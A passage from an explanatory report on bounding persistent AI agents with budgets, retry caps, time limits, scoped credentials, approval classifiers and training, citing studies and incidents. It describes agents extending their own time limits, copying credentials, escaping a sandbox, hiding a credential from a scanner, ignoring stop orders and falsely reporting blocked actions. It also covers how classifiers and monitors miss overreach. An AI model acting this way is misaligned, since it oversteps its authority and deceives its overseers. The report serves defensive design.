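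These rules are mostly about preferences and information, but the same reasoning applies to permissions. If the analyst let the agent read the locked October file on Monday, that shows only that the analyst wanted the figure that day, not that the agent may open the file again on Friday, much less open other locked files.

Even a genuine standing permission can stop fitting when circumstances change. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically should ask before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed. The permission has not expired, but the user gave it assuming the money would go to the same account.

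A stored permission is safer if the agent keeps its conditions with it: who gave it, for which task, for which account or file, and until when. For example, "May use the travel card" is dangerous to carry into the next task because a later run can misread it much more easily than "May use the travel card for the London trip in March, up to $4,000."

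## Cost budgets, retry caps and time limits

A program can check both the cost budget ("up to $4,000") and the time limit ("in March") in the travel-card permission. It can also check a retry cap, which limits the number of attempts. All three restrict how long a persistent agent can continue and how much it can use. They do not determine which actions are acceptable, and a badly chosen limit can give the agent more reason to overreach.

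### What each limit counts

| Limit | What it counts | Who can count it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost budget | Money, computing power or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) | The model's provider, a payment service or the harness | Harmful actions that cost almost nothing, such as using a colleague's password |
| Retry cap | Attempts at one action or at the whole task | The harness | A new method, if the harness counts only identical attempts |
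| Time limit | Time since the start, or until a deadline | Any clock the agent cannot change | Anything the agent does quickly, or through many sub-agents at once |

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) combines such limits in a single record, together with the task's inputs, outputs, tools and success criteria. The record can set separate budgets for tokens, web searches, rounds of work, computing time and money, and the run ends when any one of them is used up. Otherwise, a run ends when the agent meets the criteria, its time runs out, or someone cancels it.

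A harness usually gets a model call's token count only when the call returns, so it can block the next call but cannot stop the current one. The harness in *GateTruth* (2026), a study of tests for chip-design agents, checks tokens, time and tool calls only between model calls, so one long call can exceed the budget. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 when the harness stopped it.

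A harness can avoid this by reserving the highest likely cost of each call in advance and refusing any call whose reservation exceeds the remaining budget. Khan built such a system for *Token Budgets* (2026) and recorded no overspending in 382 sessions with real models. But its standard estimates reserved four to six times the actual cost, so an agent with $10 left might be unable to make a $3 call because the system would need to reserve at least $12. The method is also unreliable for models whose hidden reasoning is billed, since the usual output cap does not cover those tokens.

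Stopping an agent as soon as it reaches a limit is fine for a web search but can be harmful halfway through moving a company's files. Warning the agent earlier, for example at 80% of the budget, is safer because it leaves the remainder for finishing or undoing the current step and writing a report. A hard stop can also cut off useful work. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into efficient, reusable tools, and many runs used up the budget. Some agents did substantially better when the harness let them continue, but most still fell short for other reasons.

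Agent software commonly limits rounds and running time, but less often limits spending. In January 2026, Ye and Tan compared eight popular frameworks for building agents. All eight could cap rounds and running time, and seven fully supported token limits, but Ye and Tan found no cost budgets or deadlines for a whole task. Some providers fill part of this gap. According to Khan, Amazon's Bedrock service can cut off a session that exceeds its budget, though it cannot divide that budget among the session's agents or count spending with other providers.

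### A budget as a constraint and as a price

An agent with a budget has to solve a constrained problem. Let R be the reward for a run, C its cost and B the budget. The agent should choose the way of acting, π, that solves

maximise E[R] subject to C ≤ B,

where E is the average over runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, use this form for agents that search the web. Their agents must answer as many questions correctly as possible, and the limit on each tool's calls has to hold on every question.

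A weaker version requires only that the average cost stay within the budget, E[C] ≤ B. This version is equivalent, under standard conditions, to choosing π to maximise

E[R] − λE[C],

where λ is a price on each unit of cost. If the budget is so generous that the agent would not use it all anyway, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is roughly the extra reward the agent could earn with one more unit of budget.

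In one example of the retry model, a task is worth 100 and has a 0.9 probability of being possible, and each try at a possible task has a 30% chance of success. An agent that treats tries as free never gives up. If it must average no more than about 4.4 tries per run, its best policy is to stop after 14 failures, just as it would if it counted a cost of 2 per try.

That agent succeeds in 89% of runs, but it uses all 14 tries in about 11% of them, and almost a third of its tries go to impossible tasks. If the user instead allows at most four tries in every run, the success rate drops to 68%. An average limit lets the agent use fewer tries on easy tasks and more on hard ones, which is often what the user wants. But an average of $5 over 10,000 runs also allows 9,999 runs that cost almost nothing and one that costs $50,000. A user who could not afford that needs a limit on each run.

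Averages can also hide overspending during training. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out that if training only limits overspending across all budgets together, an agent can exceed the tight budgets and make up for it on the generous ones. Two of their methods therefore learn a separate penalty for each budget, which rises when the agent exceeds that budget too often.

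### How a tight limit can encourage acquisition

Suppose a permitted method succeeds in 5% of tries, and access that nobody granted would raise this to 50%. Tries are free, but the user has set a retry cap of n. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ without the access and 1 − 0.5ⁿ with it. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements:

| Tries allowed | Chance of success by the permitted method | Chance of success with the access | What the access adds |
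|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.64 | Almost 1 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.994 | Almost 1 | 0.006 |

An agent with 100 tries will almost certainly succeed by permitted means, so it has little to gain from unauthorised access. Reducing the cap to five tries makes that access more than 100 times as valuable. If the agent values success at 100 and counts using the access as a loss of 40, it will refrain when it has 20 or 100 tries, but not when it has one or five.

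The user can correct this without raising the cap. If an honest report of failure is worth 50 to the agent, success adds only 50 more, and with five tries the access is worth about 37 instead of 74. The aversion of 40 then outweighs it, as it does at every other cap. A tight limit is therefore much safer when the scope rules out new access and allows the agent to finish with an honest report.

The pattern changes if the permitted method cannot work, for example because the gym's rules bar the agent from the class. The access then adds 0.5 with one try and 0.97 with five, so a lower cap weakens the incentive to get it. This may help explain why agents in *ImpossibleBench*, whose tasks had no honest solution, cheated slightly more when they could submit several times. A user who does not know whether an obstacle is deliberate cannot tell whether a retry cap will strengthen or weaken the incentive.

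The effect of a cap also depends on what it counts. The figures above assume that it counts only tries at the booking, so the agent can look for access without using any up. Suppose instead that the cap covers all tool calls and that gaining access takes three. With a cap of five, the agent has two calls left to use the access, which then adds 0.52 instead of 0.74. With a cap of three, it would have none left, so looking for access would only use up its chances to book. A cap that low removes the incentive to seek access, but few useful tasks take only three calls.

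Cost budgets and time limits can have the same side effect. An agent that has nearly used up its computing budget has more to gain from using someone else's computer, and an agent with an hour left has more to gain from a shortcut than one with a week. An agent may also try to change the limit itself, as when Sakana AI's research system tried to extend its time limit instead of speeding up its experiments.

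### Cutting runs off after a number of steps

Jha and colleagues used their recorded runs to estimate what a simple limit on steps would have achieved. For each limit, they counted how many of 1,244 runs with a medium- or high-severity meltdown it would have prevented, and how many of 406 successful runs without errors it would have cut short:

| Stop after | Meltdowns prevented | Successful runs cut short |
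|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 69.8% | 49.8% |
| 5 steps | 50.1% | 35.5% |
| 10 steps | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 steps | 5.3% | 4.4% |

None of these limits offers a good tradeoff. A limit low enough to prevent most meltdowns would also stop about half of the runs that were going well, while one that let nearly all of those runs continue would prevent very few meltdowns.

The trade-off looks worse when errors are uncommon. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs succeed without an error and 65 of the other 100 end in a meltdown. A limit of ten steps would prevent 13 meltdowns and cut short about 95 successful runs, or about seven for each meltdown prevented. A limit of three, five or 20 steps would cut short ten or more successful runs for each meltdown prevented. A limit may still be worthwhile if a meltdown could destroy a database and a run that stops early can start again.

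Jha and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and it probably understates what a well-chosen limit could do. It applies the same limit to every task and harness, although some harnesses record more steps than others for the same work. Because errors made runs much longer, a limit based on the usual length of each kind of task might better separate runs with errors from the rest. The agents also did not know about the limit, and an agent that knew it had only five steps might take fewer risks or take them sooner.

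### Runs with no end

A limit can fail because it counts the wrong thing. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts and machines, and ran in OpenClaw, the program behind the gym incident. In one test, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages, although the researcher owned neither of them. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents began designing a system to coordinate their work, and one set up a scheduled job to keep checking for messages indefinitely.

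A token budget would probably not have stopped this conversation, since 60,000 tokens is about 1% of what *Agent in a Bottle* allowed for a single task, but a one-day time limit would have. Ye and Tan describe two agents in a company's research system that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The company discovered the problem when it received a bill for $47,000. This conversation lasted about as long as the first, but a modest cost budget would have stopped it within hours, well before a one-week time limit.

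In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, a researcher asked an agent to keep a file up to date and watch it for changes. The agent started two background programs that had no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly warned that they would waste resources, but it left both programs running. Such programs use no tokens and keep running after the agent's turn ends, so a time limit has to cover everything the agent has started.

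Storage needs its own limit. Another agent kept a growing record of its dealings with a researcher, who then sent it ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. The email server stopped working, and the agent had not warned its owner about the space it was using.

The researchers were looking for failures, and some of their requests had no natural end, so these cases do not show how often agents keep running unprompted. When a researcher asked an agent to check for changed files until nothing had changed, the agent finished after about three minutes. The looping cases also had little to do with persistence after failure, because the agents were doing what someone had asked and nobody had told them when to stop.

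Retry loops are the largest group in Khan's catalogue of overspending, with 27 of the 110 entries. The catalogue draws on public reports from 21 software projects. Of its entries, 63 are confirmed incidents, and most of the rest are known design gaps or feature requests. The largest confirmed loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for such problems, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common they are. Two people sorted the entries by cause, and they agreed only moderately well.

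### Retry rules from software engineering

Software engineers dealt with retries long before AI agents existed, because networks often fail for a moment and then recover. Their first rule is to retry only errors that are likely to go away. Applied to an agent, it gives roughly the following:

| Error | Usual meaning | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or server unavailable | A temporary fault | Wait and retry, after checking that the first attempt did not go through |
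| Too many requests | A deliberate limit on pace | Wait as long as the site asks, and do not look for another way in |
| Not found | A wrong address or a missing item | Check the address once, then report the problem |
| Permission denied | Often a deliberate restriction | Do not retry; report it or ask |

The check after a timeout matters most for actions with lasting effects. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a second request could charge the user twice. Many payment services let a program attach a unique number to each payment so the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it.

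The second rule is to wait longer after each failure. An agent checking a full gym class for an open spot might wait one minute after the first check, then two, four, eight and 16. It would make six checks in 31 minutes, while an agent that checks every ten seconds would make 187. Engineers also add a small random delay so that programs that fail at the same moment do not all retry together.

A circuit breaker stops all requests to a service after a set number of failures. After a pause, it lets one test request through. If that succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and if it fails, the pause starts again. A retry budget limits retries across many requests, for example to 10% of normal traffic. If 1,000 requests fail at once and each allows two retries, the service could receive 2,000 more requests. The 10% budget would limit that to 100.

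Retries multiply when several layers of software make them independently. Suppose an agent tries a booking three times, the booking tool makes three attempts each time, and the network software beneath it makes three attempts for each of those. The site may then receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests, though every layer has kept to its cap of three. If a goal loop makes the agent repeat the whole process twice more, the total is 81. The usual remedy is to let only one layer retry.

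These rules are designed for programs that repeat the same request, but an agent can respond to a failure by trying something new. If a circuit breaker blocks further attempts to open a locked file, the agent may look for a copy, ask a stranger or search for another login, and each counts as a first attempt. A retry cap for agents should count all attempts at the same aim, whatever the method. Deciding whether two actions have the same aim takes judgement, so a harness cannot do it as reliably as it can count identical calls. For permission errors, a simpler rule is for the agent to stop at the first refusal.

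### One budget for all sub-agents

Sub-agents need a shared budget because, if each has its own copy, together they can spend several times the intended total. Layers of software need a shared retry limit for the same reason.

Ye and Tan require that the spending of all agents together stay within the original budget:

Σⱼ cⱼ ≤ B,

where cⱼ is what agent j spends. They suggest holding back 10% to 15% for coordination and surprises and dividing the rest, either equally or by the expected difficulty of each part. With $100, five agents and a reserve of $10, an equal division gives each agent $18. If one finishes after spending $8, the other $10 returns to the common pool, which then holds $20 for agents that need more.

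A test of this approach used three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. In 50 trials, the agents' budgets never added up to more than the total budget. This result was close to guaranteed, because the software checked the sum when it handed out the budgets. An agent can still use more than its share before the harness stops it, as the one that used 56,000 tokens did, so the reserve has to be large enough to cover these overruns.

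Agents can instead draw directly on one shared balance, but they may then overspend it. If $10 is left and two sub-agents each want to spend $8, both could check the balance before either has paid, and together they would spend $16. To prevent this, the software has to check the balance and deduct the money in a single step, so that the second agent finds only $2. In Khan's tests, sub-agents without this protection exceeded the shared limit in all 30 runs, while those with a properly locked counter never did in 30 runs. For a single agent, a counter of four lines of code was enough.

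### Spending limits in payment systems

When an agent can spend money, a payment service can enforce a spending limit even if the agent and its harness fail to. Khan mentions ATXP, a payment provider that refuses an agent's requests once the agent's wallet is empty. A prepaid wallet is a simple and effective budget, but it does not restrict what the agent buys.

A spending mandate can limit what an agent buys, how much it spends and when. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates that the user signs digitally, so that a seller or bank can verify what the user approved. If the user is present, they approve the exact items and price. If they want the agent to buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale, they sign a mandate in advance with conditions such as a maximum price and a time. In a protocol that OpenAI and Stripe launched the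 same month, the agent passes on a payment token that works only for one seller, up to a set amount and until a set date.

If the man in the gym case had given his assistant a card for groceries, a mandate limited to his supermarket and $150 a week would have stopped it from buying a premium gym membership. Without the supermarket condition, a $100 membership would have gone through. The limit has to cover total spending as well as each purchase, since a cap of $50 per purchase still allows twenty purchases of $49. No such mandate would have protected the customer whom the assistant removed from the waitlist, because the removal cost nothing.

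### Whether agents keep to a budget they know about

Agents often exceed a budget that they are told about but that their software doesn't enforce. Lamb and colleagues gave two small open models everyday tasks in simulated apps, along with a budget and a running count of what was left. Before further training, the larger 9-billion-parameter model finished within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training it to complete tasks, without any penalty for exceeding the budget, helped only somewhat.

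Penalties worked much better, including for budgets and tasks that were not in the training data, though no method produced perfect compliance. The models kept to their budgets best when any overspending earned −1, even if the agent completed the task. This is the only simple reward in the study under which an agent always earns more by failing within its budget than by succeeding over it. However, models trained this way solved a smaller share of tasks within budget. On average, their share was 6.0 percentage points below that of the best method for each budget, compared with 3.3 points when overspending earned zero.

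More capable models also misjudge how much they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models working without a limit, then replayed each run step by step and asked the same model to estimate the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. On all four kinds of task, all five models underestimated the cost more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. In the retry model, an agent that is overconfident in this way persists too long.

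The models' late warnings were still useful. Stopping each run as soon as the model labelled it impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This is a better trade-off than a fixed limit on steps, at least for saving money. Lin and colleagues did not measure whether it also prevents overreach.

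Agents vary even more in how well they keep to time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three recent agents to work on 222 tasks for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours:

| Agent | Within 5% of the requested time | Stopped early | Ran late | Typical factor by which it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.8 |
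| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.2 |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, and at the shortest duration requested for each task it ran late 79% of the time. Most of Astra's overruns were small. These differences largely remained when the researchers swapped the harnesses, so they came mainly from the models. However, the agents were told to work for a full period, and they might respond differently if told to stop by a certain time. An agent can also keep to time without doing useful work. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then waited for the time to pass.

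Agents seem to follow limits on turns more easily than limits on time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated a job offer. They almost always reached a deal when they had a fixed number of turns. With a deadline of a few minutes, they often did much better if the software showed them how much time was left.

Showing agents their remaining budget can also make them more persistent. Liu and colleagues found that web-search agents with up to 100 calls per tool often stopped early because they concluded that they had the answer or were stuck. When the agents were given a running count of their remaining calls and advice to make the best use of them, they continued searching and found more answers. With the count and only ten calls per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of the questions in a hard search test, about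 as many as with 100 calls per tool and no count (12.6%).

That advice helps an agent find facts on the web, where another search rarely harms anyone, but an agent facing a locked file might take it as a reason to keep looking for a way in. Users can reduce this risk by telling the agent that the budget is a maximum and that leaving some of it unspent is fine. They should also avoid charging the agent for asking questions. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on 304 tasks with priced actions, makes asking a human for help an expensive action. This is realistic because people's time is valuable, but an agent with little money left might guess instead of asking.

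Even when a cap works, it can be hard to tell how much the agent limited its own token use. Ye and Tan had agents write and revise code for 70 problems. Agents with a budget of 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds of revision used 90% fewer tokens than agents with no token limit and up to six rounds. They solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The agents with the budget used only about 3,500 tokens on average, so most of the reduction probably came from the cap on rounds or from the budget reminders in their prompts. The experiment changed the budget, the cap on rounds and the reminders all at once, and it cannot show whether the agents would have kept to the budget without a harness to enforce it.

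## Making the limits hold: enforcement and training

A user can tell an agent to spend no more than $5, or give it a prepaid card with $5 on it. The instruction works only if the agent remembers, understands and follows it, while the card caps spending whatever the agent does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher whose agent started deleting her emails although she had told it to check with her first, and then ignored her order to stop. Instructions are still necessary, because no program can check a limit such as "don't bother the depot staff". But a program should enforce any limit it can check, especially where a mistake would be serious.

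### Limits the agent cannot change

The principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, is to give each program only the access its task needs. An agent that collects bus passenger counts needs only a login that can read one folder and write one file. With that login, it cannot search the rest of the drive, however it interprets its instructions. Broad access is often easier to set up, for agents as well as people. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automated check blocked the action.

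Giving an agent a narrow login does little to limit it if the same machine also holds credentials with broader access. GPT-5.6 Sol was able to copy credentials to keep a data job running because they were stored on the machine it was using. An agent should therefore run on a physical or virtual machine that holds only its own credentials.

Those credentials should expire soon, perhaps after an hour, and the agent should not be able to renew them. Expiry matters most for access that an agent leaves behind after its task. In the earlier model of how gains accumulate, people had to find each leftover password to remove it. If passwords last ten days on average, expiry removes about a tenth of them each day without anyone having to look for them.

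A cloud service can enforce a spending cap as a payment service does, by refusing further charges. But many cloud budgets only send a warning when spending passes a threshold, and the spending figures can arrive hours late. If an agent rents machines for $50 an hour and the figures are six hours late, it can overspend by $300 before anyone gets the warning.

The agent must also not be able to edit its own budget or timer. Sakana AI's research system tried to extend its time limit, which was set in a script it could change. The spending counter, the clock and the program that ends the run should be on a separate machine or account, where the agent can see how much budget and time remain but can't change them. A protected file on the agent's own machine is less secure, because an agent that gains administrator rights can edit it. Permission settings need the same protection, and Anthropic's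 *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists changes to them among the actions its approval system blocks by default.

Even an enforced limit can have a weakness, and persistence makes an agent more likely to find it. OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox after an hour of trying, where earlier models had given up. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a weakness, an agent has about a 1% chance of finding it in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000. The environment should therefore count refused attempts and end the run after a few.

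### One request for more access

The agent collecting passenger counts could not open the October file. Suppose it has a tool that can request access but not grant it. The agent asks to read that file until 5 p.m. and explains that October will otherwise stay blank.

The harness sends the request to the file's owner, since the analyst has no right to share the file. It adds facts it can verify, such as the exact file and the actions the agent has already tried, so that the owner does not have to rely on the agent's account. If the owner agrees, the drive issues a credential that can read only the October file and expires at 5 p.m. The agent copies the figure and continues the task.

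If the owner refuses or has not replied by 4:30, the agent leaves October blank and reports why. The harness then stops any programs the agent started, cancels its login and keeps the unfinished table. Treating silence as a refusal matters because an agent told to continue until someone objects could wait for the deadline and proceed.

The harness should also send the approval request before the action runs. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) found that some agents took a forbidden action and then asked permission as if they had not yet taken it. When the approver refused, the agent reported that it had been unable to complete the action. In 1,081 violations, the agent had already seen why the action was forbidden. Among these, 70% of the violations followed by such a request led to a false report, compared with 8% of the others. Part of the gap comes from one model, Muse,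 which made many of these requests and also lied often without them. But the link remained strong after the researchers allowed for differences between models and tasks.

### Approval by classifier

Long runs contain too many actions for a person to review, so some coding agents use an approval classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

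Claude Code lets some actions through without consulting the classifier, including reading and searching files, editing files in the project folder, and narrow types of action the user has allowed in advance. The classifier reviews the rest, including most commands and web requests. It first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons about the same material before making a final decision.

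The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results because they might contain an attacker's instructions. The classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised unless the user's words cover it. For example, if an agent gets a login error and starts searching for other credentials, the classifier should block the search, since those credentials may be meant for another task.

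When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decision to the user, or ends the process if the run is unattended.

In Anthropic's own tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The quick first stage alone missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, so adding the second stage increases misses but greatly reduces interruptions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

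Suppose that ten in every 10,000 actions are overreach. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier would block about eight of them and let two through, while also blocking about 40 legitimate actions. But a persistent agent may make several attempts at the same forbidden aim. If the classifier misses each attempt independently 17% of the time, at least one of three attempts will get through 43% of the time, and at least one of 20 will get through 98% of the time. These estimates are pessimistic, because a classifier that blocks one attempt will probably block a similar one. Repeated attempts still raise the risk, though, so the limit on repeated blocks matters as well as the classifier's accuracy.

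### Independent tests of the classifier

In the first independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found much higher error rates. They used 128 tasks, such as clearing out old files, that deliberately left unclear which items the agent could touch. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions, partly because the classifier never checked edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. But it also missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did check.

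In November, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* used the same 128 tasks to test a newer version of Claude Code, along with OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. It then added a statement of the permitted scope to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Test of Claude Code's classifier | Overreach missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
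|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, unclear tasks, only actions the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| *Explicit authorization scope*, unclear tasks | 54% | 37% |
| The same actions, judged again without a stated scope | 67% | 42% |
| The same actions, with the scope stated | 8% | 2% |

The third row covers only 24 out-of-scope and 52 authorised actions, and the change from 54% to 67% shows how much the classifier's decisions vary when repeated. Codex missed 93% of out-of-scope actions and Qwen Code missed 80%. These rates are good evidence that a classifier cannot reliably enforce a limit that nobody has stated. They do not estimate how often the products fail in ordinary work, because the tasks were ambiguous by design.

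Stating the scope helped the agents more than it helped the checkers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The share of tasks that Claude Code left in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94%. However, the researchers wrote the scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were complete and correct, while a user's own statement will often have gaps.

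A stronger checker did not solve the problem. Replacing Claude Code's checking model with Claude Opus 5.5 cut the misses from ten of 24 to one, but only because Opus refused to give a verdict whenever the classifier reached its second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In another set of tasks, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions with Opus as the checker, up from 23.

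Codex's checker also sometimes approved actions that it had rated as poorly authorised. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 actions as having little authorisation and medium risk, yet approved 16 of them. Its reasons usually mentioned that the action was reversible or small. An approval system should not accept low risk in place of permission, particularly when an agent can take many small steps.

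Leaving out the results of tool calls can also cause errors. A command to cancel a job may identify it only by a number, so the checker needs the earlier search results to determine whose job it is. With the scope stated, several models using one common procedure missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without those results and 4% with them. Anthropic had found that adding both the results and the agent's messages made its classifier worse at catching overreach. The two findings are compatible, since extra material can help a checker apply a clear rule but make it less accurate when the rule is unclear.

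Another approach is to judge a command by its effects instead of its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated environment, sends a checking model a short report of the effects, and undoes them if the model rejects them. Harmful outcomes fell to 6.7% of tasks in one benchmark, compared with at least 14.8% for six other systems. In another benchmark, where the harm was hidden inside a program the user had asked the agent to run, the rate fell to 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for the other systems. The comparison included auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so it does not measure Anthropic's version. The system cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, such as an email, so it has to block network access.

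### What people catch and what it costs them

A classifier that makes mistakes may still stop more dangerous commands than a tired user. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier-based auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

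The testers worked in a practice environment, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. The dangerous commands were also obvious, whereas overreach often depends on an unstated detail. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

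Setting rules in advance reduces interruptions but does not necessarily improve protection. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved each action, another relied on automatic review, and the third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

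The group that set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts per person, compared with 18.0 for the group that approved every action, but it did not reliably save time once the time spent setting the rules was included. It also blocked a smaller share of overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than with individual approval and 14.5 points less than with automatic review. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

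### OpenAI's safeguards after the pause

Approving actions one at a time can miss a plan spread across many actions. OpenAI paused its long-running model after the model escaped a sandbox and disguised a credential to get past a scanner. The company made four changes before restoring limited access.

- It turned the failures it had observed into new tests, and found that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use.
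- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory for signs that the model is getting round a limit. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
- It made it easier for users to inspect long runs and see both the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

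The third change directly addresses persistence. When an agent is blocked and tries a slightly different action, the new attempt may look harmless to a tool that checks it alone, but a monitor with access to both attempts can detect that they have the same aim.

When OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only ones that OpenAI rated low in severity. In one missed case, the model started a second coding session with fewer safeguards than the job required. Giving an agent's helpers the same limits as the agent would prevent this.

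OpenAI did not publish the number of situations it replayed, the share of unwanted actions caught before and after the changes, or the false alarm rate. It described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and was still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The replays could not reproduce every situation exactly, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so a run without a problem does not prove that a safeguard worked. The replays also covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

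In the same account, published on 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. The account does not mention the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI was just then linking to its agents. This finding therefore covers only one limited deployment, not everything OpenAI's agents were doing.

By September, OpenAI required models to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone could use them internally. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes extending the company's monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools. It also reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when researchers instruct it to, so trajectory review cannot be the only safeguard.

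### Training an agent to stop

Enforcement can keep an agent from acquiring resources or authority beyond its task, but it doesn't teach the agent to stop trying. To teach that, training has to reward the agent for stopping when no permitted method works, asking when someone could grant permission, and reporting accurately what it did. Training also needs to include similar tasks in which the agent does have permission. Otherwise, the agent could learn to abandon any task that involves a password or a payment.

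An agent may learn the right response to its training cases without learning to apply it in other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They trained one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

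When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples. Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it.

Training on conversations unlike the test worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and also improved the audit results. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

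These experiments suggest two ways to improve training that teaches agents to stop at a locked file, although none of them tested that behaviour. Training examples should explain why the agent stops, for instance because the file's owner has a right to decide. Developers should then test the trained agent on obstacles unlike those in its training data. Kutasov and colleagues also found that adding tools to the safety training tasks, even tools the model had no use for, substantially reduced misbehaviour. Before then, nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools.

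After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks.

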